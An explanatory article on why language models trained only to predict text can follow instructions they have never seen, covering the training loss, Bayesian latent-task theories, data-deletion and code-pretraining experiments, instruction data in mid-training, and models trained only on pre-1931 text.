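# Why language models trained to predict text can follow instructions they have never seen

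## What it means for a text predictor to follow an unseen instruction

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they produce a base model by adjusting the parameters of a neural network solely to predict existing text (web pages, books, code) one small piece at a time. In the second, they train the base model further, for instance on examples of good responses, so that it behaves like an assistant. Pretraining covers far more human-written text than the second stage. The finished models carry out requests that appear nowhere in their training data, and several theories trace this ability to properties of the pretraining text.

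### Next-token prediction and its loss

The pieces are tokens: words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text:

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences. A next-token predictor can therefore express any distribution over text, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out, including one in which helpful answers follow requests. (The same paper describes a simple task on which ordinary next-token training fails to find a good predictor, so "can express" is a good deal weaker than "will learn".)

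Pretraining minimises the average cross-entropy loss over all positions in the training text. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" occurs many times in the training text. In 90% of cases it sits in a list of requests and another request follows; in 10% a recipe follows. (The figures are invented, and the example treats each kind of continuation as a single token.) A model that gives probability $q$ to "another request" has an expected loss of

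$$-0.9\ln q-0.1\ln(1-q).$$

At $q=0.9$ this is 0.325, at $q=0.5$ it is 0.693, and at $q=0.1$ it is 2.083. It is lowest when $q$ equals the frequency in the text. A model that nearly always supplied the recipe would be more useful to a cook, but it would predict this text much less well.

### Continuing a request instead of answering it

Base models can continue an instruction as text instead of following it. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what later training has to correct with the tiramisu request, which the model may treat as a pattern and follow with "Give me a recipe for cake". Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the same fault in GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might return a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old (Kahn,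 *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, 2022). Leike explained that the model predicts how the text would continue on a random webpage (Axios, *An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) says that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

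Hewitt and colleagues also compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, with versions of the same models that had been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned on instructions paired with good responses). Another language model judged the responses. The base models won 2.4% and 4.7% of the comparisons, respectively, where 50% would mean equal quality.

These numbers show that a base model seldom answers when a user simply types a request, but it may still be able to do the task. Ouyang and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-3 could answer questions about code but needed more careful prompting. A later section discusses the dispute over whether instruction tuning only brings out such abilities or adds something new. Both tested models are also small and old. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues noted that developers were increasingly mixing instruction data into pretraining, so a recent base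 model may answer far more often than these did.

### Three senses of "unseen"

Almost every reasonably long prompt is new in the sense that its exact string did not occur in training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a training corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most $10^{13}$ of them. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the ones in the corpus. Because this kind of novelty is so common, it helps to ask what is new about an instruction.

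Sometimes only the wording of an instruction is unseen. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "please reply". In a model's coding data, "revert" mostly means "undo". Both the word and the task of drafting a reply are common, but they may never have appeared together in the pretraining data.

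In other cases each part of the request is familiar and the combination is new. Take the instruction "Summarise this letter as a limerick, without naming the sender", which will serve as the running example from here on. People summarise letters, write limericks and withhold names, and all three activities leave plenty of traces in text. Possibly nobody has ever done all three to one letter. Doing them one after another isn't quite enough, either, because the parts interfere with each other: limericks like to introduce a person in the first line, and here the most obvious person is the one whom the poem must not name. (The same request can be new in wording as well, if the user asks for "five lines, rhymed aabba, that keep the writer anonymous".)

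The third possibility is a wholly new task, one that requires an operation the training text never exhibits. Clear examples are hard to find, because the line between a new task and a new combination depends on what one counts as a part. A claim that a model performs a "new task" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the old parts. Tong and colleagues study complete tasks that have zero probability in pretraining but break down into steps that each have positive probability, which count here as new combinations. *Pelican Soup Framework* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2026) goes further and assumes a finite set of "atom concepts" from which the meaning of every sentence is built. If that is right, a request that can be stated in words is never wholly new, although it may still require a very long chain of reasoning.

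### What the training loss leaves open

The theories use two probability distributions. The pretraining distribution is the assumed source of the training documents, and the prompt distribution describes the texts that users give the model. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how the two differ with a prompt that lists people and their nationalities. A biography typically moves from name to nationality to occupation, but the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition that ordinary documents rarely contain. The running example is unusual in the same way, because most letters on the web do not come with an instruction to turn them into verse.

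The support of a distribution is the set of texts with probability above zero. The training data are a finite sample, so the limerick request can be missing from them and still be in the support, just as ten throws of a fair die may produce no six.

Support matters because of what the loss can and cannot determine. Write $p$ for the pretraining distribution, $q$ for the model, $z$ for a prefix or prompt, and $P(z)$ for the probability of that prompt in pretraining. The expected loss $\mathcal{R}$ then splits into two parts, as Tong and colleagues set out:

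$$\mathcal{R}(q)=\mathcal{R}(p)+\sum_{z}P(z)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid z)\big).$$

The first part is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second is a sum of KL divergences weighted by $P(z)$. A KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when they agree. In the tiramisu example, the model with $q=0.1$ has a divergence of $2.083-0.325=1.758$. The ideal predictor makes every term of the sum zero, so it matches $p$ wherever $P(z)>0$. Where $P(z)=0$, the weight is zero, so the training loss doesn't determine what a real network outputs for such a prompt.

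Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a toy language whose strings obey two rules: they contain equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, and no *a* comes after a *b*. They trained a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on such strings, then gave it prompts like *abaa*, which already break the second rule and so have zero probability. The model's completions still followed the first rule 43.7% of the time, compared with zero before training. Two further models, trained with an extra loss term on helpful or on poisoned data, reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at widely different rates, so the loss cannot explain the 43.7%. The team attributes it to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The language is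 tiny and the experiment includes no instructions or worked examples, but the same logic applies to any next-token predictor.

A low expected loss doesn't guarantee that a model continues rare prompts well, even if hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero. Real text may well be messy enough for that to be the case, but it is hard to check because nobody can observe the exact support of a real model's pretraining distribution. Suppose prompts of some kind make up one in a billion training texts, and a model continues them so badly that its loss on each is 10 units higher. Its expected loss goes up by $10^{-8}$, which no developer would notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for prompts made of worked examples, in the setting that Xie and colleagues study. For any tolerance, however small, they construct a model within that KL divergence of the pretraining distribution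 that still gets sufficiently long prompts wrong.

The loss explains more about a model's behaviour on text from the pretraining distribution than on unusual prompts. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained to predict next tokens must learn to adapt to its context on such text, with predictions that improve as the context grows. They also show that performance on any one task depends mathematically on the whole collection of tasks in pretraining. To extend this account to unusual prompts, a theory has to add an assumption about the text (for example, that unseen requests share their parts with seen ones) or about the model (for example, that the network treats similar prompts similarly). Chiang and Yogatama prove that an ideal model follows instructions, but they state that any analysis of how real networks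 generalise to prompts needs additional assumptions about the model, and they turn to experiments instead.

### Instructions and demonstrations

Users can convey a task in more than one way. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, a user who wants a story about a frog can ask for it ("Write a story about a wise frog"), supply two frog stories and leave room for a third, or type the opening of a story for the model to continue. The first is a zero-shot instruction, which is a request with no worked examples. The second uses demonstrations, which are inputs placed in the prompt with their correct outputs. In the running example, the prompt would contain several letters, each followed by a limerick about it, and then the new letter. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from demonstrations without any change to its parameters, though Riechers and colleagues use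 the term more broadly, for any improvement in prediction that comes from context.

Most of the mathematics concerns demonstrations. In Xie and colleagues' theorem, prompts contain input-output pairs, a separator token and a final input, but no instruction. According to Tong and colleagues, earlier theories typically leave the instruction out or fold it into a fixed format. Their analysis includes it, but their error bounds hold only with enough demonstrations.

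It is tempting to treat an instruction as the special case with zero demonstrations. The formula behind many of these theorems shows why that fails. They posit a latent task $t$, an unobserved variable that determines what kind of text follows. After the model has read an instruction $i$, $N$ demonstrations $(x_n,y_n)$ and a new input $x$, the probability of each latent task (the posterior) is

$$p(t\mid \text{prompt})\;\propto\;\pi(t)\,p(i\mid t)\,p(x\mid t)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(x_n,y_n\mid t),$$

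where $\pi(t)$ is how common the task was in pretraining. Each demonstration adds a factor to the product, while the instruction contributes a single factor. Say everything except the demonstrations favours a wrong task by 100 to 1, and each demonstration is three times as probable under the right task as under the wrong one. After four demonstrations the wrong task still leads, by 100 to 81. After five the right task is ahead by 243 to 100, and its lead triples with each further one. A theorem about large $N$ can therefore promise success almost regardless of how badly the prompt begins. With no demonstrations the odds stay at 100 to 1 against, and the theorem has nothing to offer.

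The reverse inference fails too, because an instruction can specify something that demonstrations leave ambiguous. Tong and colleagues point to the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", which fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". Likewise, if a few limericks happen not to mention a sender, that doesn't establish that the next one mustn't mention one.

### Five views

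The theories that follow differ in what they add to the training loss. On the first view, pretraining text already contains many requests followed by their answers, so an instruction is the opening of a familiar kind of document. On the second, the prompt is evidence about which latent task from pretraining is under way, though the main theorems are about demonstrations. On the third, language uses a limited set of operations, and a model that has learned them can combine them in new ways. The fourth view links falling prediction loss to growing competence at combining skills, including in combinations too numerous for the training text to contain. The fifth, from Chiang and Yogatama, defines an acceptable response as a continuation that contradicts neither the instruction nor the input, and it applies directly to zero-shot instructions.

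## First view: the training text already contains requests and answers

The simplest explanation is that the tasks are already in the training text. Web pages contain questions with answers underneath, foreign phrases with translations beside them, and long posts that end in a summary. A model that predicts such pages well has to predict the answers, translations and summaries.

### The argument behind GPT-2

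Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) made this case in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their training set, WebText, held about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it included many passages that happened to show translations. One page quotes a speaker who hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. Another gives an old French patent notice followed by its English translation.

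To see why a next-token predictor would learn translation from such passages, take a text that consists of a request $r$ and an answer $a$. By the chain rule, its loss splits in two:

$$-\ln q(r,a)=-\ln q(r)-\ln q(a\mid r).$$

The second term is the loss that a developer would minimise when training a model specifically to answer such requests. A predictor with the lowest possible expected loss on the whole text also has the lowest possible expected loss on the answer, so it is the best at the task too. Real training may never reach that ideal. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models did learn several tasks from text in this format, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. Ordinary web pages are much messier than such text, and they called it speculation that a sufficiently large model would learn tasks from those pages.

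The ideal model matches its training text, as in the tiramisu example, so it learns to answer when the context signals that an answer comes next. The argument therefore doesn't imply that the model will have a general habit of answering.

GPT-2's results without fine-tuning were mixed. The F1, ROUGE and BLEU scores below measure overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | What the prompt contained | GPT-2 | Comparison |
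|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | The document and the conversation so far | 55 F1 | 89 for humans |
| Summarising news | The article and "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three random sentences |
| French to English | Example sentence pairs | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs |
| English to French | Example sentence pairs | 5 BLEU | Slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |
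| Factual questions | Example questions with answers | 4.1% correct | 30–50% for systems that search documents |

Radford and colleagues call all of these tests zero-shot because they did not train GPT-2 on the tasks. Only the summarisation test was zero-shot in the stricter sense of having no worked examples. The translation and factual-question prompts contained demonstrations, and the document prompts usually included earlier questions with their answers.

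The summarisation test is the most informative about instructions. Web users write "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary, and when the researchers left the phrase out of the prompt, GPT-2's score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. GPT-2 had evidently learned that the phrase calls for a summary, even though its summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random.

Translation is the more surprising result, because the team had tried to filter non-English pages out of WebText. Only about 10 MB of French remained in 40 GB of text, or 0.025%. Fragments like the "parfum" quotation are a plausible source of the ability, but nobody removed them to test whether the model could still translate.

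### Deleting patterns from the text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, ran a deletion experiment to study how models learn from demonstrations rather than instructions. Ordinary text contains few neat lists of inputs and outputs, yet base models can use such lists. The team suspected that models learn to do this from looser repetition. For example, a medical article might say "mortality rates again in 2015" and, some lines later, "infant mortality in 2013". The two phrases follow the same template, much like two worked examples of one small task. The team calls such a pair a parallel structure.

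To find these pairs automatically, they trained a model on one phrase and checked whether it became better at predicting the other. Write each phrase as a context $c$ and a final token $x$, with subscript 1 for the earlier phrase and 2 for the later one. Let $w$ be the model's parameters and $w'$ the parameters after one training step on the earlier phrase. The strength of the pair is

$$\alpha=\ln p(x_2\mid c_2;w')-\ln p(x_2\mid c_2;w).$$

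A large $\alpha$ means that learning the first phrase helped with the second, so the two probably share a pattern. Measuring $\alpha$ separately for every pair would take too much compute, so Chen and colleagues updated the model on batches of 128 earlier phrases at once. The approximate scores correlated at 0.71 with the exact ones.

They then replaced the final token of the later phrase in each of the highest-scoring pairs with a random token. They continued training four sizes of pretrained GPT-2 on this damaged text, and trained control models on text with the same number of random replacements in random places. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, with 64 to 128 demonstrations in the prompt. Damaging the parallel structures reduced accuracy above chance by an average of 51.1%, compared with 1.5% for random damage.

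The models trained on text without parallel structures had mostly lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, but they could still do the tasks. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the largest model reached 62.4% if its training text had lost the parallel structures and 62.1% if it had random damage. Damaging tokens that depended on distant context but belonged to no parallel structure lowered accuracy by only 17.5%, so long-range dependence doesn't account for the result either.

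This is fairly strong evidence that patterns in ordinary prose help models learn from demonstrations, but I would not take the 51% as the share of the ability that comes from parallel structures.

Besides removing a pattern, the random tokens trained the models to predict nonsense where a pattern would normally continue. The effect was also proportionally smaller in larger models. Average accuracy above chance fell by 71% in the smallest model (from 17.3 to 5.1 points) and by 38% in the largest (from 38.7 to 24.0). Today's models are hundreds of times larger than that.

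### Adding code and rewriting web pages

If a model learns tasks from examples of those tasks, then text of an unrelated kind should make little difference. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested what happens when the unrelated text is computer code. They pretrained models of 374 million parameters on mixtures of English web text and code, with five random seeds per mixture, in two designs:

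- With total data fixed at 132 billion tokens, the share of code rose from 0 to 90%, so each token of code displaced a token of English.
- With English fixed at 132 billion tokens, the researchers added code on top, up to a 50% share. A model at 50% therefore saw 264 billion tokens in all. For comparison, they also trained models on equally large amounts of English alone.

Code helped most when the output had a formal structure. In one test, the models learned through fine-tuning to turn sentences like "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into logical formulas, and then had to do the same for sentence structures missing from the fine-tuning examples. Based on the fitted trend lines, going from no code to all code would raise accuracy on these new structures by 14.7 percentage points with the total amount of data fixed and by 16.5 with the amount of English fixed. The share of outputs with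 balanced brackets barely changed, so the gain doesn't seem to come from practice at closing brackets. Multi-digit arithmetic also improved, although it peaked at 40–50% code when the total amount of data was fixed.

But models that had seen more code were less accurate at turning active English sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning of word parts, interpreting indirect answers, and general knowledge. With total data fixed, more code made results on the multiple-choice tasks in a broad benchmark more variable and improved the best-performing quarter of tasks, but the change in the average was not statistically significant ($p=0.10$).

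These results are hard to explain with a version of the first view that only counts examples of each task. Code contains few sentences about hedgehogs, yet training on it helped the models parse such sentences. The models also got worse at some English tasks even when the amount of English stayed the same, so the proportions of the mixture matter as well as the number of relevant examples. Petty and colleagues consider their models too small for studying instruction following, so whether code helps with that remains open.

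*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a more direct test with instructions. It used about 18 million templates, drawn from real users' queries, to convert web documents into billions of synthetic instruction-answer pairs. Models pretrained from scratch on these pairs alone produced better free-form responses than models given standard pretraining on the same number of tokens. Text in the form of requests and answers does teach a model to respond, as the first view predicts. The comparison also suggests that ordinary web pages teach this rather inefficiently.

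### Instruction data in newer corpora

Developers now deliberately put requests and answers into the training text, which complicates the evidence for every theory of how models follow unseen instructions. Much of this data enters during mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining run. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the model then trains on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate falls. The model still learns to predict the next token during this stage, so developers can reasonably call the result a base model.

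*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes instruction and question-answer data as increasingly common in mid-training. Four of the five models in its overview of disclosed mid-training datasets used such data. The sample is small and leaves out companies that don't publish their data.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the instruction collection FLAN makes up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token mid-training mixture for OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. That is about 8.3 billion tokens, under 0.2% of the roughly 5 trillion in the main pretraining run, but it comes near the end of training and is much larger than many instruction-tuning sets. Some developers include such data specifically to prepare a model for tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes adding instruction-like text so that its models would be familiar with the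 evaluation task.

The institute's researchers measured the effect of such data in *Olmo 3* (2025). They trained one model on a 100-billion-token mixture with instructions and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning) and another on an equally large mixture without them. The average score on their tests for base models was 50.7 with the data and 48.8 without, with the largest gain in mathematics. Because the second mixture lacked both the instructions and the thinking traces, the instructions may account for only part of the improvement.

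A user may have no easy way to spot this training. Conversations given to chat models normally have special markers around each turn. *Olmo 3* reports that when the mid-training data included such markers, the model printed them in its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. The final data therefore separated instructions from responses with plain line breaks instead, so the format of the base model's output does not show that it was trained on requests and answers.

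The same team found that FLAN, which consists of templates filled with benchmark questions, contained whole validation or test sets. A supposedly new task may therefore have appeared in training with its answers. Researchers can search an open corpus like OLMo's for such overlaps, but copied chatbot output is harder to track because people post conversations and machine-written answers online, and web crawlers collect them without labels. When a recent base model follows an "unseen" instruction, it may be imitating earlier chatbots, so its success is weaker evidence than GPT-2's would be that models learn to follow instructions from naturally occurring text.

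### Models trained only on old text

One way around the problem is to train on text from before chatbots, or even computers, existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Both corpora accidentally include a little later material, so talkie, for example, can give some details of the Second World War.

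Without further training, these models answer direct questions poorly. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models to explain events and give their dates. On events before its cutoff, the base version of talkie gave a correct year and some other correct information in 2.9% of cases, while its conversational version did so in 34.5%. Instruction tuning on the larger of two datasets raised TypewriterLM's figure from 0.9% to 6.2%. The models probably improved partly because they learned to answer at all, although talkie's later training also drew on encyclopedias and may have taught it some facts.

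Surprisingly little tuning gives such a model some ability to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues tuned one version of TypewriterLM on only 1,030 examples. They built the responses from historical documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of function words. On 376 prompts suited to a historical model, a judge model rated this version's responses better 46.5% of the time than those of GPT-1900, another historical model, tuned on responses that modern models wrote freely. On 263 prompts with checkable instructions, the two did not differ significantly. The 1,030-example version did significantly worse than talkie, but a version tuned on 287,860 examples came close to talkie on most measures.

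The developers of talkie made their first instruction-response pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and similar books. They then trained talkie further with Anthropic's Claude as a judge, and Claude's average rating of talkie's instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

So a model can learn to follow instructions without pretraining on millions of web forums or chatbot transcripts. But neither project is a pure test, because Claude wrote or judged part of the tuning material in both. Old text also contains requests and answers. TypewriterLM's corpus includes parliamentary debates, court proceedings and dialogues, and its developers found ready-made exchanges in catechisms. These results are compatible with the first view if catechisms count as even loosely similar to help forums.

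Talkie's attempts at programming are harder to explain in that way. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few functions in Python, a programming language created decades later, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts per problem. The models did far worse than counterparts trained on the modern web, but they solved some problems. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small edit of an example. These results are modest and involve learning from demonstrations rather than following instructions, but examples of Python in the training text can hardly explain them.

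### From familiar requests to new combinations

The first view explains how a model handles new inputs to a familiar task. A model that has seen many letters with summaries can summarise a new letter. Radford and colleagues checked for overlap and found that none of the 30 factual questions GPT-2 answered most confidently appeared in WebText, but WebText contained many other questions and presumably the relevant facts.

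The loss argument covers the answers that follow requests in the training text, so it gives a reason to expect competent summaries, limericks and anonymised letters. It gives no reason to expect that a network can combine all three by summarising a letter as a limerick without naming the sender. The web is so large that somebody may have posted such a poem, which might account for this example, but that explanation becomes less plausible with every condition the user adds.

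Some of the experiments hint that models carry patterns from one task to another. When Chen and colleagues damaged only the parallel structures that were not exact repetitions, accuracy at copying a word from demonstrations still fell by 81.8%, even though every exact repetition remained in the text. Apparently the models had learned part of how to copy from patterns that involve no copying. This result fits the first view, but its supporters still have to explain what the different patterns share and how a network combines the shared pieces. Without that explanation, we can't use the view to predict whether a model will introduce the sender by name in the limerick's first line.

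## Second view: the prompt identifies a task learned in pretraining

On the second view, base models follow instructions by using the prompt as evidence about the kind of document they are continuing. "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" might come from a list of requests or from a cookery forum, and a model can predict the next words well only if it infers which. It then continues the text as documents of that kind usually do.

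### Predicting without knowing the task

The theory treats pretraining text as the product of an imaginary two-step process. For each document, a random draw first selects a latent task $t$ with probability $\pi(t)$, called its prior. A second random process, which depends on the task, then produces the tokens. The task might be "write a short biography" or "answer a reader's question", and it need not appear anywhere in the document. (A later section discusses a variant in which the latent variable is a kind of writer.)

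Adding up over the tasks gives the probability of a text $x$:

$$p(x)=\sum_t \pi(t)\,p(x\mid t).$$

If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a possible continuation, the rules of probability then give

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid x),\qquad p(t\mid x)=\frac{\pi(t)\,p(x\mid t)}{\sum_{s}\pi(s)\,p(x\mid s)}.$$

The best prediction is therefore an average of the tasks' predictions $p(y\mid x,t)$, each weighted by the task's posterior probability $p(t\mid x)$. A task has a large posterior if it was common in pretraining and makes this prompt probable.

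The training documents aren't labelled with their tasks, but a good enough next-token predictor must behave as if it inferred the task. This is because the expected loss is lowest when the model's predictions match $p$, and under this process matching $p$ means matching the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, in which the network learns a computationally intensive inference rule once, during pretraining, and its ordinary computation on a new prompt approximates the result. The network doesn't have to store a list of tasks or work through Bayes' rule (the formula for the posterior) step by step.

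The two-step process is a very flexible assumption. Any distribution over documents can be written in this form, for instance by saying that there is only one task or that every document has its own. The account becomes informative only when a theory specifies which tasks there are and how they differ.

### Two tasks and a cue

Suppose there are just two tasks. In 5% of documents the writer answers requests, and in the other 95% the writer goes on listing them. The tiramisu request has probability 0.002 in an answering document and 0.001 in a list. (These figures are invented too.) After the request, the posterior for answering is

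$$\frac{0.05\times0.002}{0.05\times0.002+0.95\times0.001}\approx0.10.$$

Now the user adds "Answer:" on a new line. Say this cue follows the request with probability 0.5 in an answering document and 0.005 in a list. The posterior becomes

$$\frac{0.05\times0.002\times0.5}{0.05\times0.002\times0.5+0.95\times0.001\times0.005}\approx0.91.$$

If documents that answer requests always continue with a recipe and lists never do, the probability of getting a recipe equals the probability that the text is a document that answers requests. The cue raises this probability from about 10% to about 91% without changing the model's parameters.

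The request makes it clear to a human reader what the user wants, but it only doubles the odds of answering, because people write the same words in both kinds of document. Adding "Answer:" leaves the meaning unchanged but multiplies the odds by 100. This fits the behaviour of GPT-2, whose summaries scored much better when "TL;DR:" followed the article. It also explains how a base model can fail at a plainly worded request and then manage the same task with a more careful prompt.

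### How demonstrations can work despite looking unnatural

Demonstrations are a harder case because hardly any documents resemble a prompt made of them. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an ideal predictor can still identify the task from demonstrations alone.

They assume that each latent task generates text through a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. The next state depends only on the current one, and the task determines how likely each move is. In the earlier biography example, the hidden states would stand for names, nationalities and occupations. The pretraining distribution is a mixture of the text distributions for all the tasks, weighted by the tasks' priors.

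To build a prompt, the researchers fix one task $t^*$ and generate $m$ demonstrations from it, each $k$ tokens long. The first $k-1$ tokens are the input and the last is the output. A delimiter such as a line break follows each demonstration, and the prompt ends with a new input. Tokens within a demonstration follow the pretraining distribution for $t^*$, but each new demonstration starts afresh from a separate starting distribution. The prompt is improbable because it contains repeated jumps like the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Standard theorems about posteriors converging on the truth typically require independent observations, or observations from the distribution that the model assumes, so they don't apply here either.

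The proof needs several assumptions to keep the damage from these jumps under control:

- Only a special group of hidden states can emit the delimiter, and those states emit nothing else. The delimiter must also not be much more likely under a wrong task than under $t^*$.
- The starting distribution for demonstrations must be close to what normally follows a delimiter under $t^*$. How close depends on the margin between the best and second-best answers.
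- Under $t^*$, every move between hidden states and every token must be possible, so that no prompt has zero probability.
- The task $t^*$ must be among the tasks in pretraining.

The main condition is that $t^*$ must be distinguishable from every other task $t$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(t^*\,\|\,t)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

On the left, $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average KL divergence between the prompt's distribution for the $j$-th token of a demonstration and the prediction for that token under $t$. The sum measures how much evidence one demonstration provides against the wrong task. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of a demonstration ($\epsilon_{\text{start}}$) and from the delimiter ($\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$).

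Theorem 1 then states that, as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, the predictor's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under the prompt distribution. No predictor can have a lower error rate than one that always gives this answer.

The proof compares each wrong task with the right one. Dividing the likelihood of the whole prompt under $t$ by its likelihood under $t^*$ gives a ratio that one can write as $e^{m\,r_m(t)}$, where $r_m(t)$ is the average log ratio per demonstration. Because the delimiters limit how much one demonstration can affect the next, the ratio breaks up into roughly one factor per demonstration, with a bounded error in each. In the limit, $r_m(t)$ is at most

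$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(t^*\,\|\,t)+\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Distinguishability makes this negative, so the weight of every wrong task shrinks exponentially and only $t^*$ is left in the average. The assumption about starting distributions ensures that the best answer under $t^*$ is also the best answer for the prompt.

A rough calculation shows how demanding the condition is. The error $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ equals $\ln(1/c)$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the probability that a document on task $t^*$ starts in any given hidden state. With 100 hidden states, $c$ can be at most 1/100, so $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is at least 4.6. If each token contributes 0.5 to the sum and we ignore the delimiter error, a demonstration of eight tokens contributes 4.0, which is too little. A demonstration of ten tokens contributes 5.0, and the relative weight of the wrong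 task eventually falls by about a third with each demonstration. A realistic model of language would have far more hidden states and so a larger error term. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so demonstrations may work well even when it isn't met.

Longer demonstrations help even though the extra tokens are in the input, because inputs also carry evidence about the task. Xie and colleagues also cover cases where a wrong task is too similar to $t^*$ to rule out. Such a task must make similar predictions, so confusing it with $t^*$ adds limited error. Under a smoothness assumption, this extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

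The theorem describes an ideal predictor with unlimited demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) drops the assumption of unlimited demonstrations. It splits the error into the trained model's distance from the ideal predictor and the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor. In the paper's setting, uncertainty about the type of task vanishes exponentially fast, after only a few demonstrations. The assumption of an ideal predictor matters more for real models, because a model can be extremely close to the pretraining distribution on average and still get long prompts of demonstrations wrong, as the earlier result by Reizinger and colleagues shows.

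### Training models on text with known tasks

Because nobody has a list of the latent tasks in web text, Xie and colleagues created an artificial dataset, GINC, and chose its tasks themselves. Each hidden state pairs an entity (say, Einstein) with a property (say, nationality), and a ten-by-ten table gives the token for each pair. Within a document, the entity changes slowly, as in a biography that stays with one person, while the property changes quickly, in an order that depends on the task. The training set had five equally common tasks and 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens.

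The team trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) to predict this text. They then gave the models prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations, each three to ten tokens long. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts.

Three changes to the experiment made in-context learning fail in a small transformer:

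- With training text from only one task, extra demonstrations no longer improved accuracy.
- With training text made of random transitions, the model saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but still couldn't learn from demonstrations.
- With the original training text but prompts from five new, randomly generated tasks, the model failed as well.

The first two failures support the claim that models learn to identify tasks because their training text contains several tasks, each consistent within a document; variety alone wasn't enough. The failure on new tasks matches the assumption that $t^*$ must occur in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about large models, because training on five tasks does little to make a network learn anything more general than how to tell those five apart, and the new tasks were random rather than built from familiar parts.

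GINC also produced results that the theory doesn't explain. The table shows accuracy with 64 demonstrations of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50.

| Model | Loss on held-out text | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The researchers emphasise that the 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same loss, but the difference is within the margin of error and disappears with a vocabulary of 150 (98.1% against 98.4%). The LSTM result is more convincing evidence that two models can predict documents about equally well and still differ a lot in how well they identify a task from a prompt. The LSTM's loss was slightly higher than that of the larger transformers, yet its accuracy was 11 to 15 points better. The researchers suggest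 that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. The LSTM and the transformers were pretrained on the same distribution, so the distribution can't account for the difference.

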